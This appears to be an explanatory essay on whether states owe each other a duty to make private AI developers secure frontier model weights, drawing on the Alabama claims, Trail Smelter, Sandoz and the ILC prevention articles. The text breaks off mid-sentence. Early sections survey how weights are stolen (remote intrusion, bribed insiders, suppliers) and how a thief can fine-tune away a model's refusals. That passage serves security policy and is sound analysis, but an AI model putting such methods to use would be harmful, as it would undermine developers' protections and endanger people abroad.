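# Do states owe each other a duty to keep private companies' frontier AI weights secure?

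## Frontier weights and when one state answers to another

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which encode its abilities. Private companies own most of the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A copy stolen from a company could harm people in a country whose government had no say in how the company guarded the weights. International law has not settled whether that country could then hold the company's government to account.

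### What a thief gets

In training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the model does well on an enormous body of text and other data. The finished weights are essentially a file, which a person can copy despite its size. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research organization RAND, estimates that the file runs to terabytes for frontier models.

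Almost everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights file. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both models are now old. Anyone who wanted to rebuild such a model would need the computing power, data and engineering tricks that went into it, but a thief needs far less. According to Nevo and colleagues, the weights are enough if the thief also has the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them. In 2024 they estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or less than $7 for a million words. The thief would still have to own or rent suitable servers, since a model this large will not run on a laptop.

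A developer cannot take a leaked copy back. Copying leaves the original where it was, so the developer may not notice the loss, and Nevo and colleagues warn that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. If the police find a copy and delete it, they still don't know how many others exist. Nevo and colleagues count one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

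A model's safeguards do not last long after its weights are stolen. The thief's copy does not include the developer's filters on questions and answers, its logs, or the staff who close abusive accounts. The weights themselves are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can weaken this tendency with a short round of extra training on examples in which the model complies. Models whose developers publish the weights have the same weakness, as the title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* indicates.

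### How weights get out

A leak, in the sense used here, is any unauthorized loss of a copy of the weights. RAND lists 38 ways in which an attacker could bring one about or move closer to it. Many are remote intrusions, through flaws in software or passwords that an employee has given away. Insiders are another route: an attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Suppliers are a third, because a developer runs other firms' code and equipment and lets some vendors see its information. And sometimes the developer simply makes a mistake, such as a wrongly configured system or a spare copy in a less protected place. The experts whom the researchers interviewed disagreed a good deal about what government hackers can do, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Against an ordinary technology company, the study puts the chance that a capable criminal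 group gets useful help through bribery at 60 to 80 percent. (That is the chance of a step toward the weights, which is not the same as the chance of getting them.)

Open release differs from a leak because the developer publishes the weights on purpose. The practical result can be similar, since developers lose control of weights once they are public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But the complaint at issue here is that a government tolerated poor security, not that it allowed a publication.

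Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone asks the model a great many questions through its ordinary interface and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods because its subject includes mimicry as well as theft. For a legal claim, it seems better to treat distillation and theft separately, because a government could require perfect security for the weights without stopping distillation.

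Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels to describe how well a developer guards its weights. They defined each by the strongest attack that a system at that level can probably withstand.

| Level | Attack it can probably withstand | Rough size of that attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
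| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

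The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels, since such a system can at most "plausibly be claimed" to stop these operations. In 2024 the researchers thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the strongest attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. They also said that RAND's levels are not a standard, so a developer that falls short of SL4 has not broken a rule simply by doing so. People still use the levels to measure security. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports on security reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3.

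### From a harm to a remedy

Suppose a company in one country loses its weights and a criminal gang uses them to shut down hospitals in another. The hospitals' government wants redress from the company's government. The law of state responsibility governs such a claim. No treaty sets out this law in full, so it is mainly customary, according to the textbook chapter *State Responsibility*. Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states, shown by general practice that states accept as law. The usual written guide is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. These articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, drew on an earlier version before they were finished.

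A claim starts with an **obligation**, which the articles don't supply. The Commission deliberately left the content of states' duties to other rules and wrote only about what follows when a state breaks one. The hospitals' government has to find a duty to secure weights somewhere else, and that duty must have bound the other state at the time. The date was decisive in a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, whose authorities had seized American slave ships and freed the people aboard. The umpire held Britain responsible for the early seizures, made while the slave trade still counted as lawful, but not for later ones, made after "all civilized nations" had prohibited it. Likewise, a duty to secure weights that became law in 2030 would not help the victims of a leak in 2026.

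There must also be a **breach**, meaning that the state's conduct falls short of what the obligation requires. A state can breach an obligation by failing to act as well as by acting, and the claimant need not show that anyone meant harm unless the obligation itself makes intention matter. A state also cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, which could become important because developers' security promises have been largely voluntary. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four approaches for the United States, ranging from security standards enacted by Congress to self-regulation. A government is free to choose among them as a matter of domestic policy, but if international law obliges it to regulate, it cannot answer a claim by saying that its own law required nothing of the company.

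The conduct must also be the state's own, a requirement lawyers call **attribution**. A claim over a private company looks weakest on this point, which is discussed more fully below.

According to the International Law Commission, there is no general rule that a breach requires damage; it depends on the obligation. A state that has promised by treaty to pass a certain law breaks its promise by not passing it, and nobody has to prove a loss. A duty to keep weights secure might or might not require damage, depending on how it was defined. A government that never looked at developers' security would breach a duty to supervise them even before any theft. But if the duty were to prevent harm abroad, a leak that hurt nobody might not be a breach.

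Finally, the state in breach owes full **reparation** for the injury it caused, through restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation, satisfaction (such as an apology) or some mixture of these. Restitution looks hopeless for leaked weights, since no government can recover copies it cannot find. The gang's share in the harm would not by itself reduce what the state owes. According to the commentary to the articles, there is no support in practice for cutting reparation merely because someone else also caused the damage. But the injury must not be too remote from the breach, and there is no single test for remoteness. A defendant state would have ample room to argue that hospital closures are too remote from its lax supervision, because the theft and misuse of the weights came in between.

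### Why a company's lapse is not the state's act

International law does not attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission explains that responsibility should attach to what the state does as an organization, and that private people act on their own account. A state is therefore responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of people acting under its direction or control, and of private bodies that exercise governmental authority, and for conduct it later adopts as its own. A developer that sells access to a chatbot and stores its weights carelessly fits none of these descriptions. An exception might arise if a government agency had taken over the developer's security.

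A state can still break a duty of its own by failing to prevent what private people do, and lawyers have accepted this for at least a century. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The jurists consulted by the League of Nations said that a state is responsible for a political crime of this kind only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. The ICJ reasoned similarly about the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran. It found that the seizure was not at first Iran's act, but that Iran was responsible because its authorities did nothing when they plainly ought to have stepped in.

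Both cases differ from one about weights. The authorities know about an embassy and have a specific duty to protect it. A government may know little about how a software company stores its files, and a claimant would have to establish that the government has a duty to find out.

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is closer in one respect, because it concerns businesses. According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, the Court held that private conduct is not attributable to the state, but that a state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating that conduct. Due diligence means the care a state must take to prevent a harm. *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the duty extends to regulating private actors and arises under climate treaties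 and other sources of law. The opinion does not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects it to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges joined it.

The opinion does not clearly settle anything about AI. Greenhouse gases cause harm once emitted, whereas weights cause harm only if someone steals and misuses them. But the form of the argument carries over. The claim would again be about what the government failed to do, and the company's conduct would not be attributed to the state. It is a separate question whether weights fall under the no-harm principle, which requires a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm in other states.

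### Care or success

Lawyers distinguish duties of result, which require a state to bring about a certain outcome, from duties of conduct, which require it to make a proper effort. For weights, a duty of result would require the state to ensure that no copy ever leaks, while a duty of conduct would require it to take reasonable steps to see that developers guard their weights.

The International Law Commission observes that duties to prevent something are usually duties of best efforts, meaning the state must take all reasonable or necessary measures but does not guarantee that the event will never happen. A leak alone would therefore not prove that the state had breached its duty. This is surely the more sensible reading for weights. If nobody can yet keep the strongest attackers out of an internet-connected model, no state that is home to a frontier developer could meet a duty of result,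 which would require it to prevent every leak.

The distinction is less sharp in practice than it sounds. In *Colozza*, Italy had tried a man without his knowledge and sentenced him to six years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as a duty of result, but decided the case by asking what more Italy could have done. Judges in a case over weights would probably ask much the same question, whatever they called the duty. The answer would depend on the circumstances. Besson's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023) lists relevant factors including what the state knew about the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the danger, and how likely and how severe the harm was. A government that had been warned about one developer's poor security would be in a worse position than one that had not.

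The nature of a leak also affects how long a breach lasts. A state that must prevent air pollution from crossing a border stays in breach for as long as the pollution continues, and the other state can demand that it stop. The Commission contrasts this with a duty to keep certain information from being published. Publication may leave that duty without a purpose, in which case the breach does not continue. Leaked weights seem closer to published information, at least once copies have spread. The comparison is weaker while a single thief holds the only stolen copy, since a quick investigation might still help.

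### What a court would have to decide

An obligation can come from a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or from custom. The same rules of responsibility apply to a breach of either, but how a claimant proves that the obligation exists depends heavily on its source. A claimant relying on a treaty can point to its text, while one relying on custom has to show that states generally behave in a certain way and believe they are legally bound to do so. Frontier weights are so new that there is little practice to point to, and a claimant would almost certainly have to argue that an older, more general customary duty covers them.

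No international court is known to have ruled on a claim between states over leaked weights. The argument therefore has to draw analogies from cases about other things that private people built, stole or released. Those cases can help answer whether a state already owes other states a duty to make the companies on its territory guard something dangerous and easy to carry off, and how much care that duty would require.

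## The Alabama claims: Britain pays for a private shipyard

In 1872 a tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million over warships that private businesses had supplied to the Confederacy, the breakaway South in the American Civil War. Britain was liable because its officials had not taken enough care to stop the ships, even though the government had not built them or sent them to sea. A claim over stolen AI weights would have to allege the same kind of fault.

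### From Birkenhead to the Azores

Britain declared itself neutral in May 1861. A neutral state must not help either side in a war, and a British statute of 1819 already made it a crime to equip a ship in Britain for use against a friendly power. A private yard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, nevertheless built a warship for the Confederacy under the name "290". American diplomats repeatedly warned the British government about the ship during construction. The government eventually ordered officials to detain it, but the order came too late, and the ship sailed in July 1862.

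The 290 left without its weapons. Two other vessels from Britain brought arms and equipment to the waters off Terceira, in the Azores, where it became the Confederate cruiser *Alabama*. According to DIPublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, which reproduces the tribunal's decision, the *Alabama* captured and destroyed seventy American vessels. British attempts to catch it failed. It called several times at ports in British colonies, where the authorities let it in freely instead of seizing it.

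After the war the United States demanded compensation for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other cruisers. In the Treaty of Washington, signed on 8 May 1871, the two governments referred the dispute to five arbitrators: an American, a Briton, an Italian, a Swiss and a Brazilian. The American, Charles Francis Adams, had delivered many of the wartime complaints as minister in London. In their award of 14 September 1872, the arbitrators ruled on each ship separately and cleared Britain of responsibility for several of them.

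| Ship | Had Britain failed in its duties? | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Yes | 5 to 0 |
| *Florida* | Yes | 4 to 1 |
| *Shenandoah*, before it reached Melbourne | No | 5 to 0 |
| *Shenandoah*, from Melbourne onward | Yes | 3 to 2 |
| *Tuscaloosa*, *Clarence*, *Tacony* and *Archer*, auxiliaries of the *Alabama* and *Florida* | Yes, following the main ships | 5 to 0 |
| *Retribution* | No | 3 to 2 |
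| *Georgia*, *Sumter*, *Nashville*, *Tallahassee* and *Chickamauga* | No | 5 to 0 |
| Five others | Not considered, for lack of evidence | 5 to 0 |

The arbitrators awarded the $15.5 million in gold as a single sum, without dividing it among the ships. It settled every American claim, but Britain's liability rested only on the ships marked "yes". The arbitrators awarded nothing for the cost of chasing the cruisers, which they could not separate from the general cost of the war, or for earnings that shipowners had hoped to make. They also rejected the American claims for indirect damage, according to the Library of Congress's *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872* (2023). The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign the award and wrote a 250-page dissent, though he also found against Britain on the *Alabama* itself, for separate reasons.

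### Rules agreed after the event

The treaty gave the arbitrators three rules to apply. First, a neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a country with which it was at peace. It also had to use due diligence to stop any such ship specially adapted for war in its jurisdiction from leaving. Second, it could not let either side use its ports as a base for naval operations or to take on arms and recruits. Third, it had to use due diligence to prevent violations of these duties in its ports and by anyone in its jurisdiction.

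The Treaty of Washington spared the United States from having to prove that these duties already bound Britain during the war. Britain declared in the treaty that it did not accept the rules as the law of the 1860s, but it agreed that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to follow them. In its written case, part of the Office of the Historian's *The duties which Great Britain, as a Neutral, should have observed*, the United States insisted that the rules had been law all along. Cockburn raised a difficulty with this claim in his opinion, available from Trans-Lex. The two governments had promised to observe the rules in future and to invite other maritime powers to accept them, and he could see no point in that if the rules already bound everyone. He also recalled that the American negotiators had refused to arbitrate until the principles were settled.

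The arbitrators applied a duty that the parties had agreed on beforehand, so their award is much better evidence of how much care a duty requires than of whether a state has one.

### Two measures of care

The treaty left "due diligence" undefined. Lord Cairns complained in the House of Lords that "due diligence by itself means nothing", because diligence that is enough for one power may not be enough for a greater one.

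The Americans asked for "a diligence proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state that had to exercise it. They said a neutral must be actively vigilant, try to discover forbidden plans, and use every means in its power to stop them. Britain proposed a lower standard, which the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) quotes as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns".

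The two tests would differ widely in a case about weights. If governments ordinarily left cybersecurity to companies, a government that did the same would probably pass the British test, however dangerous the model. It could easily fail the American test, especially if it were a rich state with capable security agencies.

The tribunal set its own standard rather than copying either definition. It held that neutral governments must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that either side in the war would face if the neutrals failed in their duties. It added that the circumstances of this war called for "all possible solicitude" from Britain. The International Law Commission says the arbitrators seem to have been persuaded by the broader American definition. An older study, *Responsibility of states for damage caused in their territory*, concludes more firmly that they rejected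 the British test and judged fault by how large and imminent the danger appeared, not by how much damage followed. On that reading, a court dealing with a leak of weights would ask what danger the government could see beforehand.

Even under this strict standard, Britain was not responsible for every ship. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel, the *Sea King*, and became a cruiser only near Madeira. All five arbitrators found that Britain had not failed in diligence up to that point. They gave little explanation, but their reason was probably that officials had no good grounds to suspect an ordinary-looking merchant ship.

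The case was different at Melbourne, where the *Shenandoah* secretly took on men, as Britain admitted. Three of the five arbitrators found the local authorities negligent and held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after it left the port on 18 February 1865. Cockburn argued in general terms that a government is not responsible for acts so well hidden that proper diligence would miss them. That seems right, and it is consistent with the majority's finding if careful officials would have noticed the recruiting. Secrecy would then excuse a government only where a careful government would also have been deceived. The same should apply to hackers, who nearly always work in secret.

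### "Our law did not let us"

Britain also argued about the powers its law gave it, and the reach of the 1819 statute was uncertain. In the 1863 *Alexandra* case, a British court held that proving someone had built a ship for hostile use did not prove the offense of equipping it. The United States said it had repeatedly asked Britain to amend the statute, without success.

The American case treated national law as a means of carrying out international duties. A statute might show what a state believed it owed to others, but it could not reduce what the state actually owed. In the argument printed in The London Gazette, British counsel said a state has done enough if its laws make reasonable and ordinarily practicable provision, and if it uses them promptly when needed. This was not quite the opposite of the American view, and it is a respectable position, since no legislature can foresee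 everything.

This position was hard to reconcile with British counsel's other claim that ministers could lawfully act on their own responsibility. The London Gazette records the American reply that if ministers had such powers, they had not used due diligence against the *Florida* and the *Alabama*. The Americans also argued that if officials lacked the power to stop the ships, Britain should have given it to them.

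The tribunal held that Britain "cannot justify itself for a failure in due diligence" by pleading that its legal powers were insufficient. It also held that a court ruling at Nassau, in the Bahamas, which had cleared the *Florida* while it was still called the *Oreto*, did not relieve Britain of its responsibility under international law. By the same reasoning, a government could not rely on its own regulator's certificate that a developer's security was adequate if the certificate was plainly wrong.

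The rule is sometimes stated more strongly than the award supports. The International Law Commission credits the tribunal with the remark that a neutral is obliged to amend insufficient laws, but the award contains no such remark. The United States had argued for a duty to amend, but the arbitrators said only that weak law is no excuse. The difference may be small in practice, because a state that cannot plead its weak law has every reason to strengthen it. But the tribunal did not decide that a state breaches international law merely by having no statute on weights.

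A royal commission began to review Britain's law in 1867, and Parliament strengthened it in 1870 by making it an offense to build a ship for use in such a war. The United States presented the reform as proof of what international law had already required. British counsel answered, in The London Gazette, that no nation would willingly improve its laws if each improvement counted as a confession. That answer deserves some weight today, because governments considering rules for frontier developers would have a reason to hold back if a new statute could serve as evidence against them over an earlier leak.

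### A warship and a file

Several features of the case apply well to AI weights. A private firm built something dangerous in a state that had no part in the project. Other people then used it to do harm far away, but Britain still had to pay. The government had been warned, and its law was weak. A state whose developers follow only voluntary security promises is in a rather similar position, and foreign diplomats or press reports about security reviews could warn it.

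But the duty in 1872 came from the special relationship of neutrality in war. Cockburn pointed out that a state injured by a breach of neutrality may declare war on the neutral. Governments therefore had strong reasons to accept strict duties about warships, and those reasons do not apply to a software company in peacetime. The Commission's use of the case partly answers this objection. In 2001 it cited the *Alabama* dispute to explain how much care states must take over hazardous activities in general, outside the context of war. For activities run by private firms, it required the state only to set up and apply a suitable system of regulation. The standard of care has therefore spread beyond neutrality, at least in the Commission's work. But the Commission did not take the duty itself from the *Alabama* award, and whether its articles cover weights is a separate question.

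The theft is a more serious difference. The Birkenhead yard wanted the ship to leave, and officials could have stopped it by holding one large object in a known port. A developer wants to keep its weights, so a government trying to prevent a leak has to make a potential victim guard its property better, against thieves who may never enter the country. The government could reasonably say that the developer already has a strong interest in security because it stands to lose its investment. Left to itself, though, the developer may spend too little, because it would not necessarily pay for harm done to people abroad. The Geneva tribunal did not have to decide how far a state must go to protect a business from being robbed.

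The aftermath would also differ because, once weights have spread, there is no single object to seize. Any British port could have seized the *Alabama*, and the arbitrators faulted Britain because it pursued the ship so poorly and its colonies kept admitting it.

Suppose a state does owe others a duty to see that developers secure their weights. In the spring, its government learns that a company's employees are keeping copies on poorly protected machines. The government replies that it has no legal power to inspect, passes an emergency order in the autumn, and finds that someone has already taken a copy. Under the Geneva tribunal's reasoning, its defense would be poor, because the danger was great, the warning was specific and the lack of a statute is no excuse. A government would be much better placed if it had regulated its developers sensibly and had no sign of trouble before a leading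 foreign intelligence agency broke in. Its position would resemble Britain's when the *Sea King* left London. In either dispute, the claimant would first have to prove that the duty exists, which the United States did not have to do at Geneva because Britain had conceded it by treaty.

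## Smelter fumes, the Rhine fire and whether frontier AI is hazardous

The Geneva arbitrators applied a wartime duty, but in 1941 another tribunal held Canada responsible to the United States for a private smelter's fumes in peacetime. Lawyers have cited that ruling ever since as a foundation of the no-harm principle.

### Fumes over the Columbia valley

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. Sulfur dioxide from the plant drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged land there. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage done before 1932. The two governments left the rest of the dispute to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 in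 1938 for damage between 1932 and 1937.

In the *Trail smelter case* (1941), the tribunal considered future harm. It held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct.

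Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage by treaty, much as Britain had accepted the rules applied at Geneva. But the arbitrators added that Canada had a duty to make sure the smelter complied with international law even "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". Canada had not disputed the general principle, which the arbitrators found in international decisions "from the Alabama case onward". Their ruling is therefore better evidence than the *Alabama* award that such a duty exists without a treaty.

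The arbitrators admitted that the general principle did not answer the hard question of what counts as an injurious act. They knew of no international decision on air pollution, so they relied on cases in which the US Supreme Court had settled disputes between American states. A state bringing a claim over AI weights would also be asking judges to draw analogies, but from cases less similar to its own.

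The arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case let the smelter keep operating. For a trial period, they appointed two technical consultants who could require regular reports from the plant and have instruments installed to record the gas. They then put the smelter under lasting controls. The nearest equivalent for AI weights would be outside inspectors with access to a developer's security systems.

The weakness of the comparison is that the smelter sent fumes toward the border whenever it ran, without anyone else's involvement, while weights stay where they are unless someone takes them or the developer makes a mistake. A Swiss case that the arbitrators discussed is closer because it concerned the danger that one canton's shooting range posed to another canton's territory. The endangered canton sued, and the Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting. The court later allowed it to resume once the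 other canton had improved the range, because a demand to remove every danger went too far. It added that a canton need not take more precautions near its border than in its interior. For weights, that rule would protect a government that imposed sensible rules on all its developers. It would be a poor test for a government that imposed none, for the same reason that the standard Britain proposed at Geneva was.

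### The fire at Sandoz

On 1 November 1986 a fire broke out near Basel in a warehouse of the Swiss chemical company Sandoz. Firefighters' water washed chemicals into the Rhine, which carried them downstream to other countries. A dispute with Germany followed, in which, the International Law Commission writes in its commentary to the ILC Prevention Articles, Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence because it had failed to prevent the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry.

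Sandoz resembles an AI developer more than the smelter does, because it was storing something it wanted to keep and lost control of it in a single event. Switzerland also acknowledged fault in its own regulation, and a state making a claim over lost weights would have to look for the same kind of fault.

The evidence is thin, though. No court ruled on the dispute, and the Commission supports its account with three newspaper reports from the two weeks after the fire and an article in a French law journal. A government's acknowledgment of legal fault counts toward customary law because it suggests the government felt bound. But one government's statement after one accident cannot establish a rule for the chemical industry, and it is even weaker authority on software.

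### General articles without a list

The Commission had begun work in 1978 on lawful activities that harm other states. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission member who led the work from 1997, recounts its history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. An earlier leader, Robert Quentin-Baxter, had concluded that states' practice varied a great deal except on one point, that a state where a danger arises owes other states a duty to contain it.

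The ILC Prevention Articles of 2001 express that idea as a duty of the state of origin, the state under whose jurisdiction or control the risky activity takes place. It must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm in other states, or at least to minimize the risk. It must also assess and authorize each hazardous activity in advance, and review activities already under way. The Commission cites Trail Smelter in support of authorization and Sandoz in support of due diligence. If the articles covered frontier development, a government could not rely solely on companies' promises of security.

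The articles bind states only where they reflect customary law, because they are not a treaty. Pemmaraju points out that the UN General Assembly merely took note of them.

The Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities but decided against it, partly because technology would soon make any list out of date. It also thought that the risk of most activities depends on how and where people carry them out. So the articles can cover training a frontier model and storing its weights if these activities meet the general criteria, even though the articles do not mention AI.

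### The easier tests

The activity must be one that **international law does not prohibit**. Frontier AI development meets this criterion because no general rule forbids it. The criterion allows an affected state to demand precautions without first proving that the activity is illegal, although the state cannot veto the activity. Stealing the weights is a separate activity, and its illegality does not take the developer's own work outside the articles.

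The **harm** must be to persons, property or the environment, and it must be significant, which the Commission defines as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". Its effects must be measurable by objective standards. The two states need not share a border. If a gang used stolen weights to shut down hospitals, the injury to patients would surely qualify. A campaign of false news stories would be less likely to qualify, because its effects are difficult to measure and may not harm persons or property.

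The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission considers probability and magnitude together, so a remote chance of modest harm does not count. Suppose a government estimates a one-in-ten chance that a model's weights will be stolen next year, a one-in-ten chance that the thief then attempts a major attack, and a one-in-ten chance that the attack succeeds. The combined chance of one in a thousand might be too low if the likely result were a day's disruption at a few hospitals, but it would probably be high enough if the result were an epidemic. Whether a model's weights meet the test would therefore depend on what that model could help someone do.

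The risk must also be **foreseeable**. The Commission judges this by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a company's underestimate of the danger does not make the harm unforeseeable. The assessment can change over time. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and weights could likewise become a hazard when researchers discover a new ability in an old model. States must keep looking for hazardous activities, so a government that never examined frontier models could not rely on its ignorance.

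How much a state must know about a private business was contested during the drafting. Pemmaraju connects the issue with the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant. In 1989 the Commission's rapporteur proposed that a state should answer only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that the state knew, which did not satisfy developing countries that relied on foreign companies for the information. Under the final commentary, the test is whether the state knew or should have known. That test is hardly difficult to meet for a rich country with frontier developers and capable intelligence agencies, especially since Nevo and colleagues have published 38 ways of attacking such a company.

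### Physical consequences

The last criterion is the most doubtful for weights. Under Article 1, the activity must risk causing harm in other states "through [its] physical consequences". The International Law Commission calls this "a connection of a very specific type", meaning that the activity must itself have a physical quality and the consequences must flow from that quality.

It gives the example of stockpiled weapons. Storing them does not entail that anyone will use them in war, so the articles do not cover harm from such use. But the stored materials can explode or burn, so the stockpile may carry "an inherent risk of disastrous misadventure". The articles therefore cover a depot beside a border that blows up by accident.

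On a narrow reading, stored weights are like the shells fired on purpose. The weights cannot explode or poison a river, and a copy on a thief's disk hurts nobody. Someone has to load them onto suitable servers, choose a victim and carry out an attack. The harm then comes from that person's decision and from the information in the file. Servers have physical qualities, such as the heat they give off, but the harm to the hospitals does not come from those. If useful information were enough to make an activity hazardous, a government might have to authorize the writing of a chemistry textbook.

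Even an accidental leak does not fit the example of the depot, where an accidental explosion does the damage itself. An employee who publishes weights by mistake only gives other people the chance to do damage.

A broader reading can reasonably be defended. The Commission says it adopted the criterion to keep its subject manageable, and in particular to leave out harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. Stealing weights has little in common with those policies. The Commission also requires a consequence that "does or may arise out of the very nature of the activity", and it is in the nature of weights that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run them. The eventual harm may also be entirely physical, such as ventilators stopping or a virus spreading. On this view, a leak is the misadventure, and the model's abilities take the place of the explosives' chemical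 properties.

The narrow reading fits the Commission's words better. If a thief steals a vial of a dangerous virus from a laboratory and breaks it on a train, people fall ill because of the virus's physical properties, whether or not the thief meant to hurt them. Dropping a disk of weights on the train would harm no one. The broad reading depends on treating a capacity for misuse as a physical property, which the example of the weapons seems to rule out. A court that applied the articles as written would probably leave weights out.

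That would not end the claim. The Commission limited its own project but did not find that states may ignore every danger outside it. At Geneva, Britain had to pay even though Confederate crews chose to use the ships for war, so general law has no rule that someone else's choice always breaks the link between a state's conduct and the harm. A claimant could still cite the Commission on how careful a state must be, but would need another source for the duty itself.

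### What the climate opinion adds

The ICJ's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 is the most authoritative recent statement on the duty of prevention. In it, the Court confirmed that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court applied this duty to the climate as a whole, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, as in the Trail Smelter case. It also said the duty covers the conduct of private actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control.

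The Court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" and required heightened vigilance, partly because scientists had established the risk "indisputably". The risk from stolen weights is not indisputable, because experts disagree about what a thief could do with them. A claimant might still argue for a strict standard based on the size of the possible harm. Foster explains in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm.

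Foster identifies seven elements in the Court's account of due diligence, including a national system of rules and enforcement, risk assessment, and notification of other states. States must also "actively pursue" the scientific information they need, and new knowledge can raise the standard. If the same standard applied to weights, a government would have to find out what its developers' models can do and how well the companies protect them.

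All of this assumes that the duty covers weights, but the Court wrote only about the environment. It also recalled that judges cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". Later that summer, the Institute of International Law, a learned society, also limited itself to the environment. Its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) requires vigilance over private operators and covers low probabilities of disaster, but it defines the environment as natural elements such as water, air and soil.

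Legal scholars have applied the duty to technologies that no treaty specifically covers. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, applies it to proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, though the harm there would still be environmental. Sulyok also points out that no court has yet found a breach of the duty of prevention where no material harm had occurred. So even if lax rules on weights breached the duty in theory, a government would have little to fear from a lawsuit if no weights had leaked.

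Two parts of the opinion hint that the law extends beyond the environment. The Court described the environmental duty as derived from the no-harm principle, citing the Corfu Channel case, which was about naval mines. It also took its definition of due diligence from a 2007 judgment on genocide. Foster thinks due diligence is becoming a global regulatory standard that courts read widely into international law. That seems right about the standard of care, which courts evidently apply across different subjects, but it does not follow that the duty applies as widely. If the environmental duty is one application of a general principle, there may be others, but a claimant would have to show that the principle applies to weights.

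The theft of a model is also much less closely tied to the activity a government allows than the burning of fossil fuels is. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wrote separately that governments must consider the eventual burning of fuel when they license its production, because "[f]ossil fuels are produced in order to be burned". Someone else decides to burn the fuel, but burning is the whole purpose of the product. A government can foresee that a model might be stolen, but nobody trains a model for that purpose.

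### Precaution and the right to life

An argument from human rights avoids the limits of the environmental one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) maintains that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has since spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology and become a general principle of international law, and that it can require action as well as permit it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever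 there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

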